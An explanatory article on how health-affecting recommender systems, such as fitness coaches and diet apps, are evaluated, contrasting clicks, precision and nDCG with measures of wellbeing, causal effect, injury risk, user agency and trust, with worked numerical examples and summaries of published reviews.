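# Evaluating recommender systems that affect health: wellbeing, user agency and trust as measures beyond clicks and precision

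## Health recommenders and the scores they are usually given

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks suggestions for a particular user. Online shops use them to suggest products, music services to suggest songs, and news sites to decide which stories a reader sees first. The software usually works from records of behaviour. Collaborative filtering, the most mature technique, compares one user's actions with those of many others and suggests what similar people chose. Content-based filtering suggests items similar to those a user already liked. Knowledge-based systems apply rules written in advance, such as a salt limit for people with high blood pressure.

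Health recommender systems began to appear in the research literature around 2009. *Health Recommender Systems* (De Croon, Van Houdt and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 73 studies of systems for people without medical training. Of these systems, 26 recommended food, 24 recommended lifestyle changes such as exercise or giving up smoking, 23 offered general health information and 9 dealt with a specific illness, with some overlap. A health-affecting recommender affects the body directly, because users who follow its suggestions change how they eat, exercise, sleep or rest, whereas a system that points a patient to a hospital or a forum thread does so only indirectly. For example, a watch can prompt its wearer to do an interval session, a diet app can plan a week of meals, and a wearable can advise a day off after detecting a bad night's sleep and a raised resting pulse. One system in the review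 proposes lower-carbohydrate versions of a meal the user wants, and another stops suggesting walks after dark.

Google Health Coach, an AI coach built on Google's Gemini models, does most of this at once. Google released it to subscribers worldwide in May 2026, after a preview that had more than 500,000 users according to Android Authority. The coach sets weekly fitness targets and suggests what to concentrate on each day, based on the user's "readiness", progress and the weather. Google's help page also lists meal plans and mindfulness exercises. Users can mention injuries when they start and can later change their goals by telling the coach. Google names SHARP (safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalization) as its evaluation framework, but the launch announcement reports no scores for these criteria.

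### Clicks, precision, recall and rank

The simplest score for any recommender is the click-through rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users click or open. If an app shows 200 workout prompts in a month and the user opens 30, the rate is 15%. Click-through rate is one measure of engagement, or how much people use a system. Companies also measure engagement by counting sessions or days of use.

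Precision is about the quality of the list. *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML*, a 2025 thesis on recommender data, defines it as the proportion of recommended items that are relevant, and recall as the proportion of all relevant items that made it into the list. Write $R_k$ for the first $k$ items the system recommends and $L$ for the set of items that are relevant to the user. Then

$$\text{Precision@}k = \frac{|R_k \cap L|}{k}, \qquad \text{Recall@}k = \frac{|R_k \cap L|}{|L|}.$$

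Suppose an app suggests five workouts for the week and the user does three of them. If a workout counts as relevant when the user does it, precision at five is 3/5, or 0.6. If the user also did three workouts from the app's catalogue that were not on the list, six workouts were relevant, the list contained three of them, and recall is 3/6, or 0.5.

Neither number depends on the order of the list, and users tend to notice what stands at the top. Ranking scores correct for this. The most common is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, for which *Online and Offline Evaluations of Collaborative Filtering and Content Based Recommender Systems* (2024) gives the usual formula:

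$$\text{DCG@}k = \frac{g_1}{\log_2 2} + \frac{g_2}{\log_2 3} + \dots + \frac{g_k}{\log_2 (k+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{ideal DCG@}k}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the gain from the item in position $i$, which equals $2^{r_i} - 1$ for an item of relevance $r_i$, and the ideal DCG is the DCG of the best possible list. When items are either relevant or not, a relevant item adds 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.39 in fifth. In the workout example, the best possible list would hold five workouts that the user did, for a total of 2.95. If the three workouts the user did from the list are in the first three places, nDCG is 2.13/2.95, or 0.72. If they are in the last three, nDCG is 0.45, although precision is 0.6 in both cases.

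These scores depend on where the label "relevant" comes from. In most offline evaluation, which uses recorded data instead of live users, researchers hide part of each person's history and check whether the system can recover it. In *Deep Rating Elicitation for New Users in Collaborative Filtering* (2024), for example, an item counts as relevant if the test user interacted with it. This practice is still current. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) describes recall and nDCG as the two widely used offline metrics, and notes that the hidden choices stand in for true preferences, which nobody observes. If the item is a workout, the label records that the user did it but not how it affected them.

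Uptake is a loose measure even of users' opinions. Agans, Ma and colleagues interviewed eleven people who had received a suggestion in a small pilot of a physical-activity recommender (*Supporting physical activity adoption through recommender system technology*). Eight had tried the activity, a high rate for a recommender, but the interviewees had mixed views of the system's accuracy.

### Said's "tangible recommendations"

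*Early Explorations of Recommender Systems for Physical Activity and Well-being* (Said, 2025), a short position paper from the University of Gothenburg, considers what such scores are worth when the advice concerns the body. It uses the term "tangible recommendations" for suggestions that prompt physical action, such as what to eat, when to train or how far to run. The effects are physical and add up over time, and the algorithm often has no record of them. The paper groups the resulting design problems under three headings.

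*Trust and interpretation* covers how users understand a suggestion and decide whether to act on it. Said argues that a confident but unsuitable prompt, such as one urging a tired user to exercise, can damage trust more than a cautious one. Systems should therefore state their uncertainty, give reasons, and phrase advice as guidance rather than instructions.

*Intent and alignment* concerns the user's goal. People switch between getting fitter, getting stronger and recovering, sometimes from one day to the next. A system that inferred a goal from last month's training may keep serving that goal after the user has dropped it. Said suggests letting users tag the day as one for recovery, or having the system detect signals such as reduced heart rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats, which wearables treat as a sign of strain or recovery).

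*Consequence awareness* concerns the effects of the advice, such as injury, guilt over a missed session or pressure from peers. Said does not expect a system to predict these effects exactly, but asks designers to allow for them by supporting rest, varying the routine and encouraging users to reflect.

Two invented cases illustrate the argument. Maria is a recreational runner whose smartwatch has a built-in coach. After a week of hard training, the coach recommends a high-intensity interval workout based on her heart rate variability. Maria feels exhausted, but she takes the recommendation as a sign that she should push harder. She finishes the session, strains a muscle and cannot run for two weeks. Carl is recovering from a knee injury. His wearable has learned that he likes long-distance cycling and keeps recommending hilly rides, while his physiotherapist wants him to cycle indoors at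 low resistance. Carl cannot tell the device that his goal has changed, so he starts ignoring it entirely.

The two failures would affect the standard scores differently. Carl ignores his suggestions, so precision falls and an engineer might notice. Maria completes her workout, so it counts as a success. Said calls her recommendation "technically correct" but unsuited to her situation, and elsewhere faults the system for leaving bodily context out of its logic. The paper leaves open whether the advice was sound on the data and Maria read too much into it, or the advice was bad. An evaluation would need to tell which, because it should measure her trust in the first case and what happens to people who follow the advice in the second.

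Said describes the cases as hypothetical, though modelled on real patterns of use, so they can show how harm might come about but not how often it does. Carl's case has at least a partial counterpart in a product review, *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love* (Bhatia, 2026). Bhatia once asked Google's coach whether it was fine to take two supplements together before bed, and almost every evening afterwards the coach asked whether Bhatia was keeping to that routine. Bhatia found no page showing what the coach had stored and no way to delete it, and began taking health questions to a different chatbot. A colleague and several Reddit users reported the same behaviour. This is one journalist's experience with one app. Google's coach does accept the kind of correction Carl needed, since users can tell it about an injury, but by Bhatia's account they cannot check or delete what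 it has concluded about them.

Said therefore concludes that click-through rate and precision "offer little insight into the value or risk" of advice that affects the body. The paper calls for approaches that reflect long-term wellbeing, user agency and "behavioral alignment", roughly the fit between what a system prompts and what the user is trying to do. It mentions consequence-aware evaluation, users' own assessments of trust, and methods that help people understand what the system is recommending and why. It also recommends interviews and diaries for studying how athletes, patients and casual exercisers act on such guidance. The paper has no participants or data, so these measures are untested, and it offers no formula or questionnaire that another researcher could apply.

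In a follow-up published in May 2026, *Designing Trustworthy LLM-based Wellbeing Recommendation through Controllable Interaction*, Said and Weilenmann apply the same framework to coaches built on large language models, where the wording of advice varies from one reply to the next. They propose that designers explicitly set four properties of the conversation: whether the system suggests or instructs, how direct it is, how it explains itself, and how much control the user has. For example, a coach could be set to say "You should go for a run today" or to tentatively offer a light run if the user feels up to it. Researchers could then vary one property at a time and measure self-efficacy (people's confidence that they can do what they set out to do), perceived agency and appropriate reliance. Like the 2025 paper, this is a proposal, but it is closer to a testable design.

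Neither paper defines the terms in these proposals firmly enough. Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for them, and researchers usually measure it through people's reports of their mood, satisfaction and daily functioning. User agency is a person's ability to set, change and refuse a system's goals and suggestions; Carl had very little beyond the option of ignoring the device. Trust is an attitude, the user's belief that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is the behaviour of following its advice. A person may trust a coach and still not exercise, or doubt it and go running anyway. Calibrating trust means matching it to the quality of the advice, which is a different goal from maximising it. A consequence-aware metric is any score based on what following a recommendation does to the user, including its burdens and harms.

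### What researchers have measured so far

In a review of health recommenders by De Croon and colleagues, 34 of the 73 studies involved no users in the evaluation. Precision was the most common metric among those 34, used in 18 studies; 13 reported accuracy, 11 recall and 6 nDCG. Twelve reported "performance", which in one study meant the time a diabetic patient's glucose stayed in the target range and in another meant the number of messages sent. One study of a health forum reported a trust measure without asking anyone, by scoring members' trustworthiness from their role and reputation in the community.

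The other 39 studies involved people. They had an average of 59 participants, excluding one study with 8,057, and the 17 that reported a duration lasted 68 days on average. Researchers mostly used surveys, single sessions in which volunteers tried out the system, or deployments in daily life. Only 6 studies were randomised trials, in which participants are selected at random to receive the recommender.

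Only three of those six measured an effect on health. One trial of a service that recommended mental-health apps measured wellbeing with a standard questionnaire after four weeks. A second asked participants to rate their stress. A third ran for more than three months and used blood tests to measure glucose control, but did not report its number of participants. Of the other three, one compared smokers' ratings of the messages they received, and another checked how accurately a diet system called DIETOS classified its 40 users. The last, by far the largest with 8,057 participants, measured engagement by counting weekly app sessions over 16 weeks.

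Three other reviews used different criteria for what to include. *Health Recommender Systems Development, Usage, and Evaluation from 2010 to 2022* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2022) included only systems that build a profile of the individual user. *Development and Evaluation of Health Recommender Systems* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) covered English and Chinese publications up to June 2022. The newest and largest, *Why health recommender systems struggle to reach clinical practice* (El Miayar and Berrado, 2026), covers systems for doctors as well as patients but includes only journal articles.

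| Review | Studies | Evaluation by computed metrics | Evidence on health |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Croon and colleagues | 73 | 34 involved no users | 6 randomised trials, not all with a health outcome |
| Cai and colleagues | 63, of which 59 reported an evaluation | 29 used metrics such as precision and recall | 10 measured health-related outcomes |
| Sun and colleagues | 51 | 32 used offline metrics, most often precision (13) | 10 assessed clinical effectiveness |
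| El Miayar and Berrado | 136 | 99 used offline evaluation only | 4 reported clinical outcomes alone; 29 mixed several kinds |

In every row, calculation on recorded data is more common than any measurement of health. The last row does not show that practice has become worse since 2021. More than a third of the systems El Miayar and Berrado counted are meant for clinicians, and they excluded conference papers, which removes much of the computer science that the earlier reviews covered.

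The counts of trials are less reliable. Cai and colleagues report finding no clinical trials among their studies, and note that many of the studies with users had fewer than 30. Yet they cite the same DIETOS system that De Croon and colleagues list among their six randomised trials, so some of the disagreement probably comes from how each team defined a trial. Sun and colleagues report 17 studies involving end users in their abstract but 18 in their results.

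Offline testing is cheap, endangers nobody, and lets researchers discard a poor algorithm before it reaches any patient. El Miayar and Berrado accept this, and note that 36 of their 136 systems were research exercises that nobody intended to deploy. They criticise systems that are intended for patients or clinicians but are tested only on recorded data. In their sample, 120 systems were prototypes and 5 were in routine use, and the only systems tested under real conditions had already reached a pilot or full deployment.

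*The evaluation of health recommender systems* (Ananthakrishnan, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2024) reviewed only studies with human participants, and included 36 papers on 34 systems, covering 13 health conditions. Samples ran from 1 person to 8,057, and studies lasted from a single session to three years. The reviewers thought the data suggested that recommenders can help people manage a wide range of conditions, but even among these studies, outcome measures varied too much for them to draw firm conclusions about efficacy. They reported "a distinct lack of robust scientific research".

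Narrower reviews have also found that studies rarely check whether health recommenders change behaviour. In *Health recommender systems to facilitate collaborative decision-making in chronic disease management*, Barbaric, Christofferson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 papers and concluded that these systems are mainly meant to change behaviour, but that little research checks whether they do. Three of the papers were randomised trials. In *Diet-Related Health Recommender Systems for Patients With Chronic Health Conditions*, Dong, Yun and colleagues (2026) found 15 studies of diet recommenders for people with conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Twelve included an evaluation, usually of accuracy. None tracked how the recommendations affected people's eating over time.

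Specialists set quite different priorities when asked. Yue Sun, who led the 2023 review, later ran a Delphi study, in which experts rate items in successive rounds and see the group's anonymous answers in between. In *Development of an Evaluation Index System for Health Recommender Systems*, Sun, Hou and colleagues (2025) used the ratings of 18 clinicians, officials and technical experts to choose criteria for judging a health recommender, then had a panel assign them weights that add up to 1. Safety came first with 0.289, followed by social appropriateness (ethics, policy, acceptability and feasibility) with 0.251 and effectiveness with 0.193. Accuracy received 0.020, about a seventh of the weight given to clinical safety. The experts came mainly from China, and their weights record professional opinion, not what happened to users. The weights also only partly support Said's position, because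 user trust, the first of the three dimensions in Said's 2025 paper, received 0.024, barely more than accuracy.

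## Theoretical arguments against clicks and precision as measures of benefit and risk

Companies usually count clicks as a proxy for value. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022), a synthesis by authors from universities, the BBC and companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify, defines engagement as behaviour in the ordinary use of a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. This correlation might fail for advice that affects the body, for at least five reasons. Most of the literature behind these reasons is about media and shopping, so they apply to health only by analogy, some better than others.

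### Choices are imperfect evidence of what people want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. The argument assumes that people sometimes choose what they do not want on reflection, and that a record of behaviour contains only the choice. If both are true, a platform can misjudge its users even when its owners care only about making them happy.

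The paper models a user as two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. "System 2" plans ahead, and the paper treats its preferences as the user's real ones. The user goes through items, such as videos, one at a time. An item is worth $\bar v$ to system 2 on average, and the time it takes would be worth $W$ if spent elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability $q$, called the content's "span", that system 2 wants to continue, and a probability $p$, called its "moreishness", that the item triggers system 1 and the user moves on to the next one automatically.

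A session then has two phases. While system 2 is still interested, the user gains $\bar v - W$ per item, and this lasts for $1/(1-q)$ items on average. Once system 2 has had enough, the user leaves at the first item that fails to hook system 1. That takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs $W$, because the user gets nothing from them and could be doing something else. Adding the phases gives the expected benefit $S$ and the expected session length $T$:

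$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

System 2 also decides whether to visit. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

Suppose $\bar v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.5$. With no moreishness ($p = 0$), the user sees 2 items and gains 4. If the platform raises $p$ to 0.75, the session grows to 5 items but the gain shrinks to 1. At $p = 0.8$ the user sees 6 items and gains nothing, and just above that the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness can vary, the level that maximises session length leaves the user with no net benefit. The platform could instead keep $p$ at zero and offer content that holds system 2's interest for longer, with $q = 0.8$. The session would again be 5 items long, but the user would gain 10 instead of 1, a difference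 that an engineer who sees only session lengths cannot detect.

A recipe app that keeps suggesting tempting desserts fits this model quite well. Exercise fits it less well, because system 1 in the model can only prolong use, never cut it short, whereas the usual problem with workouts is that people don't do the ones they planned. Clicks would then understate the benefit of a suggestion, since a user may reject one that they would have been glad to have followed.

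The best objection comes from the same paper. If no item is very moreish and all items are worth about the same, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result available. More exactly, if $p$ never exceeds $\alpha$ and $\bar v$ always lies within $\beta$ of some value $v_0$, the user loses at most

$$2\beta\,E[T^*] + \frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha},$$

where $T^*$ is the session length under the content that is best for the user. With items all worth 3 and at most a 5% chance of being hooked, the loss is no more than about 0.16. The authors compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. Engagement is therefore good evidence for some content and bad evidence for other content, and session lengths alone do not reveal which kind a platform has. The authors suggest finding out with short surveys, for example by asking people how much time they had wanted to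 spend and comparing it with the time they did spend.

### What the user would have done anyway

A coach that suggests a run every Tuesday to someone who runs every Tuesday will have perfect precision and no effect. The benefit of a recommendation is the difference it makes compared with no recommendation, and acceptance records only one side of that comparison. In the notation of Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, a study at Spotify, $Y(1)$ is whether a user plays something if the app recommends it and $Y(0)$ is whether they play it if the app does not. For users with characteristics $x$, the effect of recommending is

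$$\tau(x) = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid x\,].$$

Click-through rate reflects only $Y(1)$, what users do when an item is recommended, so it can rank two systems in the wrong order. For example, if a coaching app's users follow 60 of every 100 suggestions but would have done 55 of those workouts anyway, the app causes 5 workouts. A rival whose users follow 25 and would have done 5 anyway causes 20, even though its acceptance rate is less than half as high. Companies often compare recommenders with A/B tests, which randomly split users between two versions of a product. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) points out that comparing click-through rates this way does not solve the problem, because users might have clicked the same items without either recommender.

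Clicks on a recommendation overstate its effect when people would have found the product anyway. Someone shopping for winter gloves, for instance, may well look for a hat without any prompting. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, studied this error using nine months of Amazon browsing by 2.1 million people. They looked for products that had a sudden surge of visitors while direct visits to the product recommended beside them stayed flat. Flat direct visits suggest that general interest in the recommended product had not changed, so the researchers attributed the extra click-throughs during the surge to the recommendation. Across more than 4,000 such products, they estimated that at least 75% of recommendation click-throughs would probably have happened anyway. They caution against extending the figure to other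 products or sites.

The Spotify study seems to support the opposite conclusion, but it shows only that roughly 7% of recommendations were dispensable. Spotify already withholds a small random share of its recommendations, and the researchers used those cases to predict which users would find particular content unaided. They then stopped recommending that content to those users. In a two-week test on millions of users, the number of recommendations shown fell by 7.1%, while listening to recommended content fell by a statistically insignificant 0.37%. Vlontzos and colleagues infer that about 93% of the original recommendations were reaching people who would not otherwise have found the content. The test does not establish this, because the team had set its cut-offs beforehand to reach a target reduction in recommendations without hurting consumption.

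Their explanation for the high figure is still a reasonable objection to the argument. Spotify's home page promotes music and podcasts that many listeners have few other ways of discovering, and when a recommender is the main way to find something, clicks come close to measuring the recommender's effect. This may be true of a coach that introduces a stretching exercise the user has never heard of, but probably not of one that reminds a runner to run. In either case $Y$ is only a behaviour, and a workout that the recommendation caused can still injure the user.

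### Rare and severe harms

An injury that follows an accepted suggestion never lowers precision, as with Maria, the invented runner in Said's paper. Rare injuries also barely change the acceptance rate, but a few severe ones can outweigh many small benefits. Suppose two workout recommenders, A and B, each make 1,000 suggestions. Users accept 300 of A's, and 15 of those sessions end in injury. They accept 200 of B's, and 2 end in injury. If an accepted suggestion counts as both clicked and relevant, A scores higher than B on both click-through rate and precision, at 30% to 20%.

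If each safe session counts as a benefit of 1 and each injury as a loss of 30, A has 285 safe sessions and scores 285 − 450 = −165, while B has 198 and scores 198 − 60 = +138.

The loss of 30 is an assumption, and the verdict depends on it. For a loss of $L$ per injury, A scores $285 - 15L$ and B scores $198 - 2L$:

| Loss per injury | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 196 |
| 5 | 210 | 188 |
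| 10 | 135 | 178 |
| 19 | 0 | 160 |
| 30 | −165 | 138 |
| 99 | −1,200 | 0 |

B ranks above A once the harm of an injury exceeds the benefit of 87/13, or about 6.7, safe sessions. Someone who trains four times a week and has to stop for two weeks, as Maria did, misses eight sessions, before counting pain or treatment. If most injuries are sore muscles that clear up by the weekend, A may well be the better system. The ranking depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit, so doubling the benefit of a session has the same effect as halving the harm of an injury.

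The injury counts are also uncertain, because measuring rare harm takes far more sessions than measuring clicks. If B's true risk were 3% per session instead of 1%, it would cause an average of six injuries in 200 sessions and score 14 with a loss of 30 per injury. A system with that risk would still cause two or fewer injuries in 200 sessions about 6% of the time.

*Sustainability Evaluation Metrics for Recommender Systems* (2025) proposes a simpler harm metric, the harmful-item exposure rate, which is the share of recommended items that someone has flagged as harmful. It gives every flagged item the same weight and treats harm as a property of the item. That may work for hate speech, but an interval training session is harmful only to certain people at certain times. The media recommender in *First, do no harm* (2026) adjusts to the person. As a user's estimated vulnerability rises, it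 removes harmful items from the top ten and adds supportive ones, and its nDCG falls slightly. A team that selected systems on nDCG alone would therefore prefer one without this protection.

Even a total that includes injuries does not show who suffers them. A's 15 injuries might be spread evenly, or nearly all might fall on people returning from an operation. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023) point out in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* that two systems with the same average score can give users very different experiences, and that an improvement on average can leave some people worse off. They want researchers to report how results vary across users and groups, but accept that averages are useful because a team choosing one system needs an unambiguous comparison.

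A stronger objection to harm-based scoring is that doing nothing also harms people. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 1,100 medical consultation tasks, using specialists' ratings of which actions would help or hurt the patient. Their score penalises bad advice and missing good advice, with more weight on severe errors. Individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. A hypothetical adviser that recommended nothing would have made potentially severe errors in 37% of cases.

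These cases came from doctors who had already asked a specialist for help, so inaction was likely to look bad. A healthy runner who skips an interval session risks much less. Still, a coaching system that only prescribed rest would cause no training injuries but would be useless, so a metric that accounts for consequences must measure benefit as well as harm.

### Delayed and cumulative effects

A user clicks on a suggestion within seconds, but changes in fitness or weight, like overuse injuries, develop over weeks or months. If a runner accepts six hard sessions in eight days and strains a calf during the last one, the app still logs six successes. Checking for injury after each session would be better, but it would attribute the strain to the sixth suggestion alone, when the whole sequence caused it. Diets raise the same difficulty, since salty dinners may do considerable harm over a year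 even though a single one matters little.

Most recommenders in use do not predict that far ahead. Stray and colleagues call them "myopic" because they predict a user's immediate response to the next set of items and rank the items accordingly. Users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in a recommender, so a short test can miss much of its effect. Stray and colleagues see promise in reinforcement learning, in which software learns from sequences of actions and their later results, but note that companies have mainly used it to increase long-term engagement. They also describe a method that calculates the share of unhealthy content in everything each user has seen over time and penalises the system for the users with the highest shares. A fitness app could apply the same idea to hard sessions without rest days.

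Developers need early measures because they cannot wait a year to choose between two versions of an app, and so much else happens in a person's life in that time that the recommender's effect is hard to isolate. Stray and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and expect that systems built for long-term outcomes may need easily collected early measures as substitutes. Clicks are only one candidate. Soreness the next morning, resting pulse and skipped sessions are available almost as soon and are closer to the long-term outcome.

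Evaluators still have to check that the early measure predicts the later result, and for whom. *PROXIMA* (2026), a framework for judging such measures, warns that a measure can track the later result well overall but move in the opposite direction in particular groups. A high daily step count, for example, might be a good sign for most users but a bad one for people with an injured knee.

### Metrics that become targets

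Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. Stray and colleagues give the example of teachers who "teach to the test" when exam scores decide pupils' progress. For recommenders, *PROXIMA* cites clickbait, which raises click-through rate while making users less satisfied. The argument assumes that some ways of raising the metric don't serve the goal, and that optimisation will find them. A team that tunes a coach for acceptance could suggest what users already do, stick to easy sessions, or word its prompts so that refusing feels like failure, each of which would improve the score without making anyone healthier.

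Optimising a metric does not always undermine its goal, however. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the goal as $G = M + \xi$, where $M$ is the metric and $\xi$ is the discrepancy between them. It represents optimisation by looking only at cases where $M$ exceeds a threshold $m$, and then raising $m$. In the strong form of the law, the expected goal, $E[G \mid M > m]$, falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. When there is no Goodhart effect, the metric stays informative and the expected goal rises to its maximum. Similarly, in the content model of Kleinberg and colleagues, longer sessions harm the user when they come from moreishness but benefit the user when they come from lasting interest. Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to keep checking a metric against its goal, but it does not prove that every target fails.

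Measures that replace clicks can also be gamed. Developers judged on injuries can reduce them by recommending rest, and developers judged on a wellbeing questionnaire can improve the scores by sending it out after easy days. Stray and colleagues advise designers to identify what a metric leaves out and to monitor the gap over time. This is as necessary for metrics that measure consequences as for click-through rate.

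### The case for engagement

Advice that nobody opens helps nobody. This is the strongest defence of engagement, and none of the five arguments refutes it. If a system makes $N$ suggestions, users follow a share $a$ of them, and following one has an average effect $e$ on the user, then

$$\text{total effect} = N \times a \times e.$$

When $a$ is zero, the total is zero, however good the advice. Wu and colleagues found something similar among 101 physicians who wrote treatment plans with and without access to an AI assistant. Many barely used the assistant when they had it and missed much of the benefit. Because the physicians decided how much to use it, differences in results between heavy and light users may partly reflect other differences between the physicians.

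Engagement data also have practical advantages. They are available immediately and, according to Stray and colleagues, are many orders of magnitude more plentiful than survey answers. Return visits are better evidence of value than session length because, in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the impulsive system can prolong a visit but only the reflective system decides to make one. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are therefore a warning sign.

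The formula also shows the limit of the defence. In the injury example with a loss of 30, A has a higher $a$ than B (0.3 against 0.2), but its $e$ is −0.55 while B's is +0.69, so raising A's acceptance rate would only injure more people. Benefit requires people to follow some of the advice, but they can do that without clicking, as when someone reads "take a walk" on a locked phone and goes. More use is not always better either, because someone who has learned to plan their own training may need the coach less. Very low use is good evidence that a system is not helping, but high use does not reveal the size or sign of $e$. Finding those takes trials that measure health.

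### Whose idea of welfare?

Every alternative to counting choices requires someone to decide what is good for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that what the reflective self prefers is good for the user, and the injury example sets the harm of one injury equal to 30 sessions. A runner who would gladly risk a strain to finish a first marathon could object that this was a considered choice and that the designer has overruled it. Formal welfare rules for when a recommender should stay silent, such as those in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), can also be criticized as paternalistic.

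Defenders can reply that clicks are not neutral either. Stray and colleagues argue that every method involves value judgements, because somebody has to choose which outcomes to consider and whose preferences count. A company that ranks workouts by acceptance has chosen to favour what users want when they see the prompt. Measuring harm also doesn't restrict anyone, since an evaluator can publish A's injury rate and leave the runner free to use A. The charge of paternalism is much stronger when a system uses the score to withhold options.

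Designers can also take the weights from users. They could ask runners how many sessions they would give up to avoid an injury, and set $L$ from each person's answer. Stray and colleagues report that companies already train models to predict how users would answer satisfaction surveys, and describe a food-donation service where the people affected by the ranking rule helped design it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) proposes that systems also learn people's preferences about their own preferences. It does not treat all influence as manipulation, because users often consent to it, as when someone installs a running coach and may well want to come to enjoy running.

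Settings and controls are a weaker reply than they seem. According to the synthesis, most recommender controls attract no more than a few per cent of users. In one experiment, people were more satisfied with a system whose controls had random effects, so users can feel in control when they are not.

Asking the user does not always help. Stray and colleagues consider a recommender that can infer that someone has an eating disorder, and suppose that research shows dieting videos to be bad for such people. They ask, without answering, whether it would be reasonable or even obligatory to refuse this user's request for dieting videos. A diet or exercise app could face the same request, and its evaluators would have to decide whether granting it respects the user's agency or harms the user.

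## Evaluations without users: recorded data, audits and expert ratings

Evaluators don't need to recruit users to measure some of what clicks leave out. They can check recommended meals against nutrition standards, calculate how far users could change a system's suggestions, or ask experts to judge the system. None of these methods measures how the advice affects people, so each relies on an assumption, for example that people will eat the suggested meals.

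### Nutrition scores

Food recommenders suit this approach because researchers can estimate the nutrients in a recipe by matching its ingredients to a national food database. They then need a standard for what counts as healthy. *Food Recommender Systems* (2017), a survey of the field's early work, describes two. One is the traffic-light system that the UK Food Standards Agency (FSA) designed for food packaging:

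| Per 100 g | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | up to 3 g | up to 17.5 g | more, or over 21 g per portion |
| Saturated fat | up to 1.5 g | up to 5 g | more, or over 6 g per portion |
| Sugars | up to 5 g | up to 22.5 g | more, or over 27 g per portion |
| Salt | up to 0.3 g | up to 1.5 g | more, or over 1.8 g per portion |

To get a single score, researchers give 1 point for each green light, 2 for amber and 3 for red, so a recipe scores between 4 (very healthy) and 12 (very unhealthy). Suppose 100 g of a lasagne contains 8 g of fat, 4 g of saturated fat, 3 g of sugars and 0.9 g of salt. It gets three ambers and a green, for a score of 7. But a 400 g portion contains 32 g of fat, 16 g of saturated fat and 3.6 g of salt, all above the portion limits, so the three ambers turn red and the score rises to 10. Ignoring portion size would make the same dinner look much healthier.

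The other standard adapts World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines to recipes. Protein should supply 10–15% of the energy, carbohydrates 55–75%, fat 15–30%, and sugar and saturated fat less than 10% each. There is also a minimum for fibre and a maximum for sodium. An evaluator can count how many of these seven ranges a recipe meets. The two standards sometimes disagree. Plain steamed cod gets four green lights under the FSA standard but fails the WHO ranges for protein, carbohydrates, fat and fibre, because nearly all its energy comes from protein. The WHO ranges describe a whole diet, so a single dish can fall outside them without doing harm.

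The survey also gives a formula for whether a recommender would improve on what people already eat. For each user, it adds up the FSA scores of the recipes they liked in the past and subtracts the scores of the recommended ones:

$$\Delta\text{FSA} = \sum_{u} \Big( \sum_{i \in \text{past}_u} \text{fsa}_i - \sum_{j \in \text{recommended}_u} \text{fsa}_j \Big).$$

Lower scores mean healthier recipes, so a positive result should mean that the recommendations are healthier than the user's past recipes. But as printed, the formula compares totals, so it works only if both lists are the same length. A user with 20 past recipes averaging 7 and 10 recommended recipes averaging 9 gets 140 − 90 = +50, although the recommendations are less healthy. Comparing averages would solve this.

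### The trade-off with predicted liking

Healthier recommendations may score worse on precision, because precision measures how well recommendations match recorded choices, which are often unhealthy. *Advancing Sustainability via Recommender Systems* (2024) cites earlier research that found users of recipe websites interacted most with the least healthy recipes. Li and Tao (2024), in *MealRec+*, found that users preferred less healthy meals and that the recommenders they tested also suggested less healthy ones. However, no public dataset recorded whole meals, so they constructed meals from dishes that a person had reviewed on a recipe site within a set period. The person may not have eaten those dishes together.

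The usual compromise is to rank food by a weighted average of predicted liking and healthiness. Suppose a system predicts how much a user will like three dinners on a scale from 0 to 1, and converts FSA scores to the same scale, with 1 as the healthiest:

| Dinner | Predicted liking | Healthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Macaroni cheese | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Chicken stir-fry | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Lentil salad | 0.40 | 1.00 |

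The macaroni ranks first if healthiness has less than about 35% of the weight, the stir-fry if it has between about 35% and 44%, and the salad if it has more. The designer's choice of weight therefore determines which dish people see first.

Zhang, Nelson and colleagues (2024) object in *MOPI-HFRS* that such weights are subjective. Their food recommender instead looks for a Pareto optimum, where no goal can improve without another getting worse. Usually many such optima exist, from very tasty to very healthy, so the method still settles on one compromise, even though no one sets a weight by hand.

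### Recent food benchmarks

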